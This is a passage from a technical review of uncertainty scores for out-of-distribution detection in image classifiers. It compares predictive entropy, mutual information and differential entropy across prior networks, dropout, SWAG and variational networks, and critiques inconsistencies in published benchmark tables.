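| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
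| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 96.3 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 96.7 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.6 | 83.7 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.9 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 89.2 | 86.9 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

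The choice of score hardly matters for the prior network. The largest gap in any row is 0.6 points, and differential entropy always matches or beats the other scores. Malinin and Gales attribute the small gaps to the datasets, which have distinct classes and therefore few ambiguous images.

The dropout network's two scores differ more. Mutual information does better than predictive entropy by 0.3 to 0.7 points when the network was trained on SVHN, but worse by 1.6 to 6.9 points when it was trained on CIFAR-10. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so the small gains may not mean much, but the 6.9-point deficit with SVHN as the OOD set is harder to dismiss. Malinin and Gales take the weak CIFAR-10 results as a sign that, on complex tasks, it is difficult to control how posterior samples disagree.

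Mutual information beat predictive entropy mainly in the tests where averaging over dropout passes improved on the ordinary network. In five of the twelve tests, averaging raised the AUC-ROC of entropy at least a point above that of the ordinary network's softmax entropy, and mutual information did better still in all five. In the other seven, averaging changed little or made things slightly worse, and mutual information trailed predictive entropy in six of them. Mutual information depends entirely on the disagreement between dropout passes, which seems to help on some pairs of datasets and not on others.

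The prior network beats the dropout network in every row, but the comparison is unfair because only the prior network saw outliers during training. Those outliers were artificial digits for MNIST, CIFAR-10 for SVHN, and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. In two rows of the table, the OOD images therefore come from the same collection as the training outliers, although Malinin and Gales kept the test images out of training. An anonymous conference reviewer of their paper wrote that the experiments "lack controls and may be too simple to validate the method". A dropout network trained to give uncertain predictions on the same outliers would have been a useful control. Li and colleagues argue that OOD detection methods pursue the wrong objective and that training on outliers does not fix this. The unequal training does not affect comparisons between scores within one network, since all of that network's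 scores come from the same training.

Malinin and Gales also used the scores to find in-distribution images that the network had misclassified, and the scores ranked differently on this task. For the prior network on MNIST, the AUC-ROC was 98.9% for predictive entropy, 98.6% for mutual information and 92.9% for differential entropy. Maximum probability was slightly better than all three, at 99.0%. For the dropout network on CIFAR-10, it was 92.0% for predictive entropy and 90.4% for mutual information. Misread digits are often ambiguous, so a score's sensitivity to ambiguity helps it find errors, but the same sensitivity makes it less useful for OOD detection.

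### Digits under heavy noise

Malinin and Gales first studied ambiguity using three artificial classes, each a round cluster of points. They trained a small prior network with 50 hidden units on well-separated clusters, then on overlapping ones. With separate clusters, predictive entropy and differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere. With overlapping clusters, predictive entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it did not distinguish the two regions. Differential entropy stayed low wherever there were training data and rose outside.

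They then made MNIST ambiguous by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to both the training and test images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the standard deviation of the noise was 1.5 times the full range from black to white. The OOD images came from Omniglot.

| Network | Score | AUC-ROC without noise | AUC-ROC with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
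| Dropout | Predictive entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Dropout | Mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior network | Predictive entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior network | Mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior network | Differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Predictive entropy becomes nearly useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in both the dropout network and the prior network. This is expected from its definition, since a digit under that much noise could be any of several digits, and a good classifier should spread its probability over them.

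The AUC-ROC of the dropout network's mutual information falls less, but it still drops by 20 points. The sampled networks may have partly fitted the noise in their training images, each differently, as Saran and colleagues suspected of networks trained on wrong labels. Noise may also make Omniglot characters harder to distinguish from digits, which would lower the AUC-ROC of any score. The experiment can't separate these two causes.

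The dropout network's entropy figures are identical to those of the ordinary network, although the main results give the dropout network 99.2 on the same clean test, so one row may be a copy of the other. Malinin and Gales also say they added the noise during training and evaluation on MNIST, which leaves it unclear whether the Omniglot images were noisy too. If they were clean, a network could have recognised them by their lack of noise, and the 99.8% for differential entropy would be less impressive.

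The prior network's mutual information scores 22.3% on the noisy digits, which means it ranks most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing its sign would raise this to 77.7% but give only 0.5% on the clean digits, so the right sign depends on how ambiguous the training data are.

### Why mutual information reversed

The cause is probably the loss that Malinin and Gales used in 2018, which handles images with conflicting labels poorly. Suppose half of the noisy images of a certain kind are labelled 1 and half are labelled 7, and the target Dirichlet has a parameter of 910 for the labelled digit and 10 for each of the other nine. These parameters add up to a precision of 1,000, the value they used for MNIST.

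The loss is lowest when the network's Dirichlet gives each class the same average log probability as the mixture of the two targets. For the digit 1, that average is −0.09 under one target and −4.66 under the other, so the mixture's average is −2.37. The 7 has the same mixture average, and each of the other eight digits averages −4.66 under both targets. Turning these averages back into probabilities gives 0.093 each for the 1 and the 7 and 0.0095 for each of the others, a total of only 0.26.

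The further this total falls below 1, the more the probabilities have to vary. For a Dirichlet with very high precision, the total is close to 1, because the average of the logarithms is close to the logarithm of the average when the values hardly vary. For the flat Dirichlet over ten classes, it is 0.59, so a total of 0.26 requires a density with more of its mass near the edges and corners of the simplex. The parameters of the best fit are all below 1, at 0.73 for the 1 and the 7 and 0.31 for each of the other digits.

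The table compares this density with the densities for a clear 7 and an outlier, assuming the network reaches its targets exactly. It also includes the ambiguous digit under the reversed loss, which averages the targets' parameters.

| Input | Parameters | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 7 | 910 once, 10 nine times | 0.50 | 0.004 | −39.4 |
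| 1 or 7, original loss | 0.73 twice, 0.31 eight times | 2.22 | 0.72 | −19.8 |
| 1 or 7, reversed loss | 460 twice, 10 eight times | 1.08 | 0.004 | −37.8 |
| Outlier | 1 ten times | 2.30 | 0.37 | −12.8 |

Under the original loss, the ambiguous digit has almost the same predictive entropy as the outlier and about twice its mutual information, but a lower differential entropy. This matches the noisy test, where predictive entropy was close to chance, mutual information ranked inputs backwards and differential entropy worked. Mutual information and differential entropy also moved in opposite directions in the three-Dirichlet example, where parameters below 1 raised the first and lowered the second. The calculation explains the order of the scores but not the exact percentages, because real noisy digits vary in how ambiguous they are and no network fits its targets perfectly.

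The clean MNIST results show a trace of the same effect. In separating MNIST from Omniglot, the prior network's mutual information had an AUC-ROC of 99.5% and a precision-recall area of 97.5%, while the other two scores had 100.0% on both. If 0.5% of the digits (about 75 of the 15,000 in the test) scored above every Omniglot character and the rest scored below, the AUC-ROC would be 99.5% and the precision-recall area 97.3%. A few naturally ambiguous digits with parameters below 1 could account for the lower figures.

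### What the reversed loss changed

In their 2019 paper on the reversed loss, Malinin and Gales also attribute low precision on ambiguous inputs to the original loss, but they do not say that the parameters fall below 1.

They trained prior networks with both losses on the artificial problem with three overlapping clusters, using outliers from a thin shell around the data. With the original loss, expected entropy was the same across the whole training region, even though the labels were far more ambiguous in some parts than in others. Mutual information was higher along the class boundaries than outside the training region, the same reversal seen on the noisy digits. With the reversed loss, expected entropy was highest where the classes overlapped, and mutual information was low near the training data and high outside the training region.

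Differential entropy was low near the training data and high away from it with either loss. With the reversed loss, it also rose somewhat where the classes overlapped, so Malinin and Gales suggest that it then measures total uncertainty, as predictive entropy does. The effect is small in the table above, where the ambiguous digit scores −37.8 and the clear one −39.4, while the outlier scores 25 points higher than either.

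They did not repeat the test on noisy MNIST, so they have no direct measurement of how much the reversed loss would have raised the 22.3%. But they compared the losses on clean photographs, using mutual information as the score. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with two standard deviations over five training runs where reported.

| OOD set | Ensemble of five ordinary networks | Prior network, original loss | Prior network, reversed loss |
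|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 89.5 | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 98.2 ± 1.1 |
| LSUN | 93.2 | 91.6 ± 1.7 | 95.7 ± 0.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 95.7 ± 0.7 |

The reversed loss was better by about three to four points on LSUN and TinyImageNet and made no clear difference on SVHN. It also cut the classification error from 14.7% to 7.5%. The 2018 networks for CIFAR-10 had avoided such a high error with an extra cross-entropy term in the loss. Malinin and Gales left that term out here to compare only the two divergences.

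Fixing the loss did not remove the dependence on outliers. A prior network trained on CIFAR-100 with the reversed loss and TinyImageNet outliers reached 100.0% on LSUN and 84.8% on SVHN, but only 57.8% on CIFAR-10. The ensemble, trained without outliers, reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10. Malinin and Gales attribute the prior network's low CIFAR-10 score to how poorly the classifier learned CIFAR-100 and to the choice of outliers, not to the loss.

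### Digits between two classes

In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset designed to include ambiguous digits, which is a less crude approach than making digits ambiguous with heavy noise. They argue that predictive entropy is unsuitable for OOD detection because it leads detectors to flag ambiguous in-distribution images, and that commonly used curated datasets hide this problem.

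The Dirty-MNIST training set combines 60,000 MNIST images with 60,000 artificial digits, called Ambiguous-MNIST. To make the artificial digits, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and can turn a code back into an image. They mixed the codes of two digits and decoded the result to get a picture somewhere between them, such as a shape that could be a 4 or a 9. They then drew several labels for each picture from the probabilities given by an ensemble of classifiers. FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, serves as the OOD set.

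One step in constructing Ambiguous-MNIST favours mutual information. Many mixed codes decode to junk that resembles no digit, so the researchers used an ensemble to keep only pictures with low epistemic and high aleatoric uncertainty, and they measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information. They later discarded that ensemble and trained new networks, but similar networks will probably agree about the same pictures. Low mutual information on Ambiguous-MNIST is therefore partly a result of how the pictures were chosen. Excluding the junk is still reasonable, because it would hardly count as in-distribution.

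In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of five networks on data with a single input variable. The data had two ambiguous regions with a gap between them. All five networks had high softmax entropy in the ambiguous regions. In the gap, softmax entropy could be high or low and differed between networks. Predictive entropy was high in both the gap and the ambiguous regions, whereas mutual information was high only in the gap.

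Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for in-distribution inputs, because it describes how the labels of such an input would vary. An image of a shoe has no distribution of digit labels, so its expected entropy reflects only how the networks extrapolate.

The conference version of the same work, Mukhoti and Kirsch (2023), reports results for three single networks trained on Dirty-MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the OOD set. The AUC-ROC of softmax entropy was 84.2% for LeNet (a small early convolutional network), 84.0% for VGG-16 and 83.0% for ResNet-18. Predictive entropy, unlike softmax entropy, needs several networks, but its errors have the same cause, a heavy overlap between the entropies of the clothing pictures and those of the ambiguous digits.

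Their own remedy fits a Gaussian for each class to the features in a network's last hidden layer and flags inputs where the resulting density is low, without using entropy or posterior samples. This gave 99.9% for the ResNet-18, which they had trained with a constraint that preserves distances between inputs, but only 71.4% for LeNet and 89.0% for VGG-16, which had no such constraint. Without the constraint, a network can map clothing and digits to the same features. The density does not show whether a digit is ambiguous, so they still use softmax entropy for that.

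### Why ordinary benchmarks missed it

The weakness of predictive entropy is hard to see on clean photographs, where it had a higher AUC-ROC than mutual information in four of five tests. Mukhoti and colleagues trained ensembles of five Wide-ResNets and averaged their results over 25 runs. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, predictive entropy and mutual information had AUC-ROCs of 97.7% and 97.2% on SVHN, 92.1% and 91.3% on CIFAR-100, and 90.1% and 90.9% on TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the figures were 79.5% and 77.0% on SVHN and 83.0% and 82.8% on TinyImageNet.

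Mukhoti and Kirsch repeated the comparison with four other architectures. Across all five, predictive entropy was ahead in 15 of 25 tests and mutual information in 10. The largest lead was 7.6 points for predictive entropy and 3.9 for mutual information. These results alone give a slight reason to prefer predictive entropy, even though it fails on ambiguous data.

Mukhoti and Kirsch also list the scores used in ten well-known papers on OOD detection or uncertainty. Six used the maximum softmax probability of a single network. Only two used mutual information: the 2018 paper by Malinin and Gales and a later one on compressing an ensemble into a single network. Mukhoti and Kirsch write that none of the ten examined whether predictive entropy confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. That claim is too strong, since the test with noisy digits did examine this and found predictive entropy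 close to useless in that test.

### The share of ambiguous images

Predictive entropy's AUC-ROC depends on the share of ambiguous images in the test. When the in-distribution images are of two kinds, the overall AUC-ROC is the average of the AUC-ROCs against each kind, weighted by their shares. Suppose softmax entropy separated clothing from clean digits perfectly. With equal numbers of clean and ambiguous digits, an overall AUC-ROC of 84% would then mean 68% against the ambiguous ones. With six ambiguous digits for every clean one, the same network would have an overall AUC-ROC of about 73%, even though the entropy it assigns to each image would be unchanged.

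*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses Dirty-MNIST to test a network that outputs a density over the simplex, again with FashionMNIST as the OOD set. Its test set has 10,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, whereas Mukhoti and Kirsch describe a test set with 10,000 of each. Although both test sets are called Dirty-MNIST, results on them are not comparable unless the researcher reweights them.

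It is safer to test clean and ambiguous inputs separately. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on both clean and ambiguous digits, then tests them separately on clean digits, ambiguous digits and clothing. The ambiguous digits should have high aleatoric uncertainty and the clothing high epistemic uncertainty. An AUC-ROC for clothing against ambiguous digits alone would directly measure how well a score separates the two, and would not depend on the proportion of clean to ambiguous digits.

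In all these tests, the network is trained on many ambiguous images. Mutual information is low for an ambiguous image only when the posterior samples agree that it is ambiguous, which they have to learn from training. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout network, trained on ordinary MNIST, did not settle on an even split for the half-rotated 1. If ambiguous images are rare in training but common in use, the samples may disagree about them almost as much as about an out-of-distribution image such as a shoe, and mutual information will flag both.

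## A benchmark of all three scores on five kinds of model

Mitros and colleagues (2020) tested entropy, mutual information and differential entropy on the same twelve OOD tests with five kinds of model. They concluded that differential entropy is especially effective with a Dirichlet prior network and that entropy works best with the other models. Mitros's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Neural Networks for Out of Distribution Detection*, gives the full results for all three scores, which do not support the claim about the prior network. The results also include seemingly useful values of mutual information for networks that by definition have none, so some columns must be mislabelled.

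### Five models and twelve tests

All five models use the same architecture, WideResNet 28x10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. The baseline is an ordinary network with one set of weights. The other four are a Monte Carlo dropout network, a SWAG network, a Dirichlet prior network and a joint energy model. A joint energy model treats a classifier's logits as an unnormalised joint log density over images and labels, so the model can also learn which images are likely. Mitros and colleagues call all four alternatives Bayesian, but only dropout and SWAG draw several sets of weights. The four methods date from 2015 to 2019, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest and less useful for choosing a method.

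The training sets were CIFAR-10, SVHN, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-100. For each training set, every model was tested on three OOD sets drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the bedroom photographs in LSUN. The prior network also needs outliers during training, which came from one of its three OOD sets: CIFAR-100 for the network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN for the one trained on CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 for the other two. As in the original tests by Malinin and Gales, the test images were not used in training.

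Two models trained badly on some datasets. The prior network for CIFAR-10 diverged under the settings Malinin and Gales published, and it classified only 88.1% of test images correctly, against 95.1% for the ordinary network and 96.5% for SWAG. Its AUC-ROC for detecting LSUN images by entropy was 83.3%, eleven points below the original result. The joint energy model was only 83.2% accurate on FashionMNIST, against 95.3% for the ordinary network. Mitros and colleagues attribute most of the joint energy model's poor detection to the training settings they chose.

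The next table shows the average of the twelve AUC-ROCs, in per cent, for each model and score. Brackets show Mitros's reported average gain over the ordinary network.

| Model | Entropy | "Mutual information" | "Differential entropy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 |
| Prior network | 94.1 (+6.5%) | 94.4 (+6.7%) | 94.4 (+8.6%) |
| Dropout | 90.9 (+2.8%) | 91.1 (+2.7%) | 90.9 (+4.4%) |
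| SWAG | 94.1 (+6.6%) | 94.0 (+6.3%) | 91.7 (+5.5%) |
| Joint energy model | 81.1 (−8.0%) | 80.7 (−8.6%) | 77.2 (−10.7%) |

The joint energy model does worse than the ordinary network under entropy almost entirely because of the three FashionMNIST tests. Without them, the joint energy model averages 86.6% and the ordinary network 86.9%.

### Gains over a baseline that moves

Each gain compares a model with the ordinary network under the same score. A score that works badly on the ordinary network therefore raises every other model's gain, even if that model's own AUC-ROC doesn't change. For example, dropout's average AUC-ROC is 90.9% under both entropy and differential entropy (the two differ by less than 0.02 points), but its gain is 2.8% under entropy and 4.4% under differential entropy.

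The prior network's gain over the ordinary network rises from 6.5% under entropy to 8.6% under differential entropy, again mostly because the ordinary network does worse. In points, the prior network's average lead grows by 1.6, from 5.6 to 7.2. Its own improvement accounts for 0.3 of those points, and the ordinary network's decline accounts for the other 1.3. The decline comes entirely from the three tests with CIFAR-10 as the training set. Across the other nine, the ordinary network does slightly better under differential entropy than under entropy.

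The individual results show how misleading the percentages can be.

| Training set | OOD set | Ordinary: entropy | Ordinary: "differential entropy" | Prior: entropy | Prior: "mutual information" | Prior: "differential entropy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.27 | 80.67 | 85.60 | 83.89 | 85.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.72 | 82.71 | 98.90 | 94.22 | 93.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 88.83 | 85.09 | 83.30 | 80.94 | 82.49 |
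| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.19 | 92.89 | 99.10 | 99.23 | 99.26 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.58 | 94.44 | 99.60 | 99.79 | 99.80 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 92.97 | 92.66 | 99.70 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 91.20 | 91.93 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 99.52 |
| FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 94.59 | 95.61 | 99.60 | 99.67 | 99.73 |
| FashionMNIST | LSUN | 93.34 | 94.34 | 99.80 | 99.90 | 99.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.25 | 77.73 | 85.15 | 85.64 | 84.71 |
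| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.52 | 83.54 | 92.64 | 92.55 | 91.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 77.22 | 74.97 | 86.38 | 97.36 | 96.82 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, the prior network's AUC-ROC is five points lower under differential entropy than under entropy. Its percentage gain over the ordinary network is still higher under differential entropy (13.6% against 10.2%), because the ordinary network's AUC-ROC falls by seven points.

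For the prior network, each of the three scores is best in four of the twelve tests. Differential entropy leads by 0.01 to 0.06 points in its four, and all three scores are above 99% in those tests. Its average is slightly higher than that of predictive entropy only because of one test, CIFAR-100 against LSUN, where it is ahead by 10.4 points. Without that test, predictive entropy averages 94.8% and differential entropy 94.2%.

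Averaging percentage gains also gives that test extra weight, because gains can be larger where the baseline is weak. A perfect detector could improve on a baseline of 94.58% by at most 5.7%, but on a baseline of 74.97% by as much as 33.4%. This weighting can change the ranking of models. Under entropy, SWAG has the larger average gain, but the prior network has the higher average AUC-ROC, by 0.01 points. The two are effectively tied on AUC-ROC, although SWAG was not trained on outliers.

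Mitros reports one value for each model and test, without the spread over repeated training runs. When Malinin and Gales trained prior networks five times on similar photographs, two standard deviations came to about one point. Differential entropy's average lead of 0.3 points disappears when one test is left out, so it is not evidence that this score suits the prior network best. The test on noisy digits, where only differential entropy worked, is still the better evidence for using it with prior networks.

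For SWAG, entropy did better than differential entropy by 2.4 points on average, but the best score depended on the training set. Entropy was best in all three tests with networks trained on SVHN, differential entropy in all three with FashionMNIST, and mutual information in the six with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One network per training set is too few to tell whether this pattern reflects the data or chance variation between training runs.

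A summary table of the gains, which appears in both the paper and the thesis, contradicts the detailed tables. It lists dropout's gain as 6.48% under entropy and 6.24% under mutual information, but the detailed tables list 2.76% and 2.73%. The 6.48% is exactly the prior network's gain, so somebody probably copied the wrong figure. Mitros uses the summary to rank the models and so places dropout second under mutual information, but dropout is third under all three scores in the detailed tables.

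### What the entropy results support

Readers can accept only the entropy column as reported. It gives predictive entropy for dropout and SWAG, and the entropy of a single network's prediction for the other models. In this column, dropout and SWAG each beat the ordinary network in eleven of the twelve tests, by an average of 2.4 and 5.6 points respectively.

The team became more confident in this advantage over the summer of 2020. MacNamee, Pakrashi and Mitros (2020) wrote in a July workshop abstract, *A Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, that Bayesian models "on certain occasions marginally outperform" conventional networks. A month later, in the version for a computer vision conference's workshops, Mitros and colleagues concluded that Bayesian methods improve detection. The entropy results support the later conclusion, at least for SWAG on these datasets.

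It is less clear that disagreement between posterior samples produced the improvement. SWAG also centres its samples on an average of the weights over many training steps, rather than on the final weights from ordinary training. A single network with those averaged weights might have detected OOD images better than the baseline. The benchmark doesn't include such a network, so it can't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of sampling.

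The ordinary network's entropy is also a weak baseline. Mitros lists published results for single networks with other detectors, and with CIFAR-10 as the training set, at least one of these detectors beats all four alternatives on each OOD set. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of the training classes reached 93.9%, compared with 91.9% for SWAG. The best published results were 99.5% on SVHN, where the prior network reached 98.9%, and 97.6% on LSUN, where SWAG reached 95.1%. The alternatives compare better with CIFAR-100 as the training set, where SWAG had the highest figure on SVHN and the prior network had the highest on CIFAR-10. These results come from different training runs in different laboratories, so only the larger gaps mean much.

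### Mutual information where there should be none

The ordinary network has zero mutual information for every image, so its AUC-ROC should be 50% in every test (or 0% by the formula in the thesis, which gives no credit for ties). But Mitros reports 86.37% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and between 77% and 95% elsewhere. The same discrepancy appears in a later experiment with artificial clusters of points, where a small ordinary network gets 63.6% under mutual information and 61.6% under entropy.

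The thesis does contain the right definition. Its background chapter defines epistemic uncertainty as predictive entropy minus expected entropy, computed over samples of the weights. But the benchmark chapter refers the reader to a different formula, the general definition of mutual information between two variables:

$$I(X;Y) = \iint p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx\,dy$$

The thesis has $q(x)$, apparently a misprint, where this version has $p(y)$. A larger problem is that Mitros does not say what $X$ and $Y$ are. In the thesis's general notation they are the input and its label, but the mutual information between those two is a single number for a whole dataset of labelled images, so it cannot rank the images within it.

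Mitros and colleagues suggest that one variable might be the entropy of the predictions and the other the entropy of a mixture of Dirichlets. That does not work either, at least as written, because each entropy is a fixed number for a given image and trained model, and a fixed number has zero mutual information with anything.

The formula in the paper also lacks the logarithm. It averages the ratio $p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$ itself. Applied to labels and posterior samples, this would give

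$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\big(p_c^{(m)}\big)^2}{\bar p_c} \;=\; 1+\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{\bar p_c}$$

For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), the result is 1.12 and the mutual information is 0.063. The excess over 1 is twice the variance approximation to mutual information, so this would be a usable measure of disagreement. But it can't explain the ordinary network's results, because with one set of weights the variance is zero, so every image scores 1 and the AUC-ROC is again 50%.

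The "mutual information" that Mitros and colleagues computed for dropout seems to have been nearly a copy of predictive entropy, perhaps because they computed it from the averaged prediction and not from the individual passes. Its AUC-ROC differs from that of entropy by between −0.04 and +0.46 points. For the ordinary network the range is −0.04 to +0.63, and the difference has the same sign as dropout's in all twelve tests. Malinin and Gales, who did measure disagreement between dropout passes, found mutual information up to 6.9 points below entropy.

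The mention of a Dirichlet suggests one possible explanation. If a program turns each model's output for an image into the parameters of a Dirichlet, it can compute mutual information and differential entropy for every model, including the ordinary one. If the parameters were the exponentiated logits, mutual information would depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect entropy, so such close agreement would be surprising. If the parameters were the probabilities themselves, the precision would always be 1 and the level would have no effect. A ten-class prediction with 0.9 on one class and the rest spread evenly would then have an entropy of 0.54 and a mutual information of 0.39, and a uniform prediction would have 2.30 and 1.46. The two scores would usually rise together, though not always. This explanation is a guess that fits the figures, and the published definitions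 neither confirm it nor rule it out.

Differential entropy has a similar problem. The thesis describes it as the continuous counterpart of relative entropy and defines it as

$$-\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

This formula is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two densities, so it can never be positive. It also depends on a second density $q$, which true differential entropy does not involve. If $q$ is the flat density on the simplex, the formula equals the differential entropy plus the constant $\ln\,(K-1)!$, which is 12.8 for ten classes, and it ranks images in the same order. But Mitros describes the score as measuring uncertainty between in-distribution and OOD data. If $p$ and $q$ were the densities of those two datasets, the formula would give a single number for the pair of datasets and no score for any image.

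Malinin and Gales distinguished the different kinds of mutual information and left table cells empty where a model does not define a score. The benchmark fills every cell, so one heading covers different quantities or, for the ordinary network, a quantity with no clear definition.

The prior network's columns may well contain the standard Dirichlet versions of the scores, since that model outputs a density. That reasoning doesn't apply to dropout and SWAG, so their tiny differences between entropy and "mutual information" are not evidence that the two scores detect OOD inputs equally well. Comparing the scores for these two models would require recomputing the mutual information from the separate predictions of the sampled networks.

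### Class overlap, precision and outliers

Like the other scores, differential entropy does worse when the OOD classes resemble the training classes. For the ordinary, dropout and SWAG networks trained on CIFAR-10, its lowest AUC-ROC was against CIFAR-100, the most closely related of the three OOD sets. The tables therefore give little support to Mitros and colleagues' remark that maximum probability, entropy and mutual information are sensitive to overlap between the in-distribution and OOD classes, whereas differential entropy seems more sensitive to the target precision of the Dirichlet.

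Only the prior network has a target precision, and the benchmark does not vary it. Suppose the network meets its targets exactly, with a mean probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. Lowering the target precision from 1,000 to 100 would raise a clear digit's differential entropy from −39.4 to −32.4 and its mutual information from 0.004 to 0.038. An outlier with a flat Dirichlet distribution would still score far higher on both, at −12.8 and 0.37. So the precision should not matter much for ranking clear digits against outliers, as long as training succeeds. It may affect whether training succeeds, and the authors found the prior network very sensitive to its settings.

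Overlap between classes could explain some of the weak results more directly. CIFAR-100 has a class for beds and the LSUN images are all bedrooms, which may partly explain why the ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 did worst on LSUN. The paper also suggests that training on outliers may not help when the classes overlap. Consistent with this, the prior network for CIFAR-10 scored slightly below the ordinary network on CIFAR-100, even though it had trained on other CIFAR-100 images. But that network had failed to train properly, so the overlap may not be the cause.

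In a later chapter of the thesis, Mitros trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 with SVHN images as outliers, using a new loss that pushes its predictions for the two apart. Its entropy detected SVHN with an AUC-ROC of 99.95%, up from 81.5% for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 the AUC-ROC fell from 78.3% to 69.6%, and on LSUN from 77.2% to 61.5%. Mitros attributes these declines to CIFAR-100 covering much of what the OOD sets contain. That may be part of the reason, but the outliers were house numbers, which a network can learn to recognise without learning anything about unfamiliar animals or bedrooms. The prior network trained with the same outliers improved on all three OOD sets, so training with them does not always worsen detection of other OOD data.

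Mitros also tested the models on adversarially altered CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network's entropy was usually lower for these than for clean images, giving an AUC-ROC of 13.67%. Dropout raised this to 36.54%, still below chance, and SWAG raised it to 73.81%.

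## Predictive entropy against mutual information and the width of the posterior

Raina found mutual information slightly worse than predictive entropy in nearly every test, and Raina and Schmah later found it far worse with one training set. There is no obvious reason for mutual information to do worse on clean images, since few of them are ambiguous. Raina and Schmah blame the prior over the weights, but the details of the two studies suggest that the spread of the approximate posterior is a more likely cause.

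### Eight tests with variational networks

Raina trained a small convolutional network (LeNet-5) on MNIST and a larger one (ResNet34) on CIFAR-10, using mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight its own Gaussian. The OOD sets included KMNIST (Japanese characters), Places365 (photographs of scenes) and Textures (pictures of surfaces and patterns). The table gives the AUC-ROC in per cent, then the percentage of OOD images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Raina introduced the "logit disagreement" score.

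| Training set | OOD set | AUC-ROC: predictive entropy | AUC-ROC: mutual information | AUC-ROC: logit disagreement | Missed: predictive entropy | Missed: mutual information | Missed: logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 98.8 | 95.8 | 98.1 | 6.0 | 28.6 | 8.7 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 99.8 | 96.0 | 99.4 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 97.3 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
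| MNIST | notMNIST | 96.0 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 22.1 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 21.6 | 33.6 | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 36.9 | 41.9 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 94.9 | 93.9 | 95.0 | 37.1 | 43.8 | 34.0 |

Predictive entropy has the higher AUC-ROC in seven of the eight tests, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. On KMNIST, mutual information leads by 0.03 points, which is effectively a tie. The two scores differ much more in the proportion of OOD images they miss. A detector based on mutual information misses 28.6% of the clothing images and one based on predictive entropy misses 6.0%, although their AUC-ROCs differ by only three points. Raina attributes this to a longer tail in the distribution of mutual information. If some ordinary digits get unusually high scores, the threshold has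 to be high to accept 95% of all ordinary digits, and many OOD images then fall below it.

Each row comes from a single training run, so the half-point gaps on notMNIST and CIFAR-100 could disappear in another run. The same two networks produced all eight rows, which makes seven wins out of eight weaker evidence than if each row had used a separately trained network.

### Disagreement between logits

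Mutual information measures disagreement between posterior samples after the softmax, which can hide large differences in their logits. Suppose two samples assign the winning digit logits of 10 and 20, and both assign the other nine digits a logit of 0. The winning digit then has probabilities of 0.9996 and 1.0000, so the mutual information is nearly zero even though one logit is twice the other.

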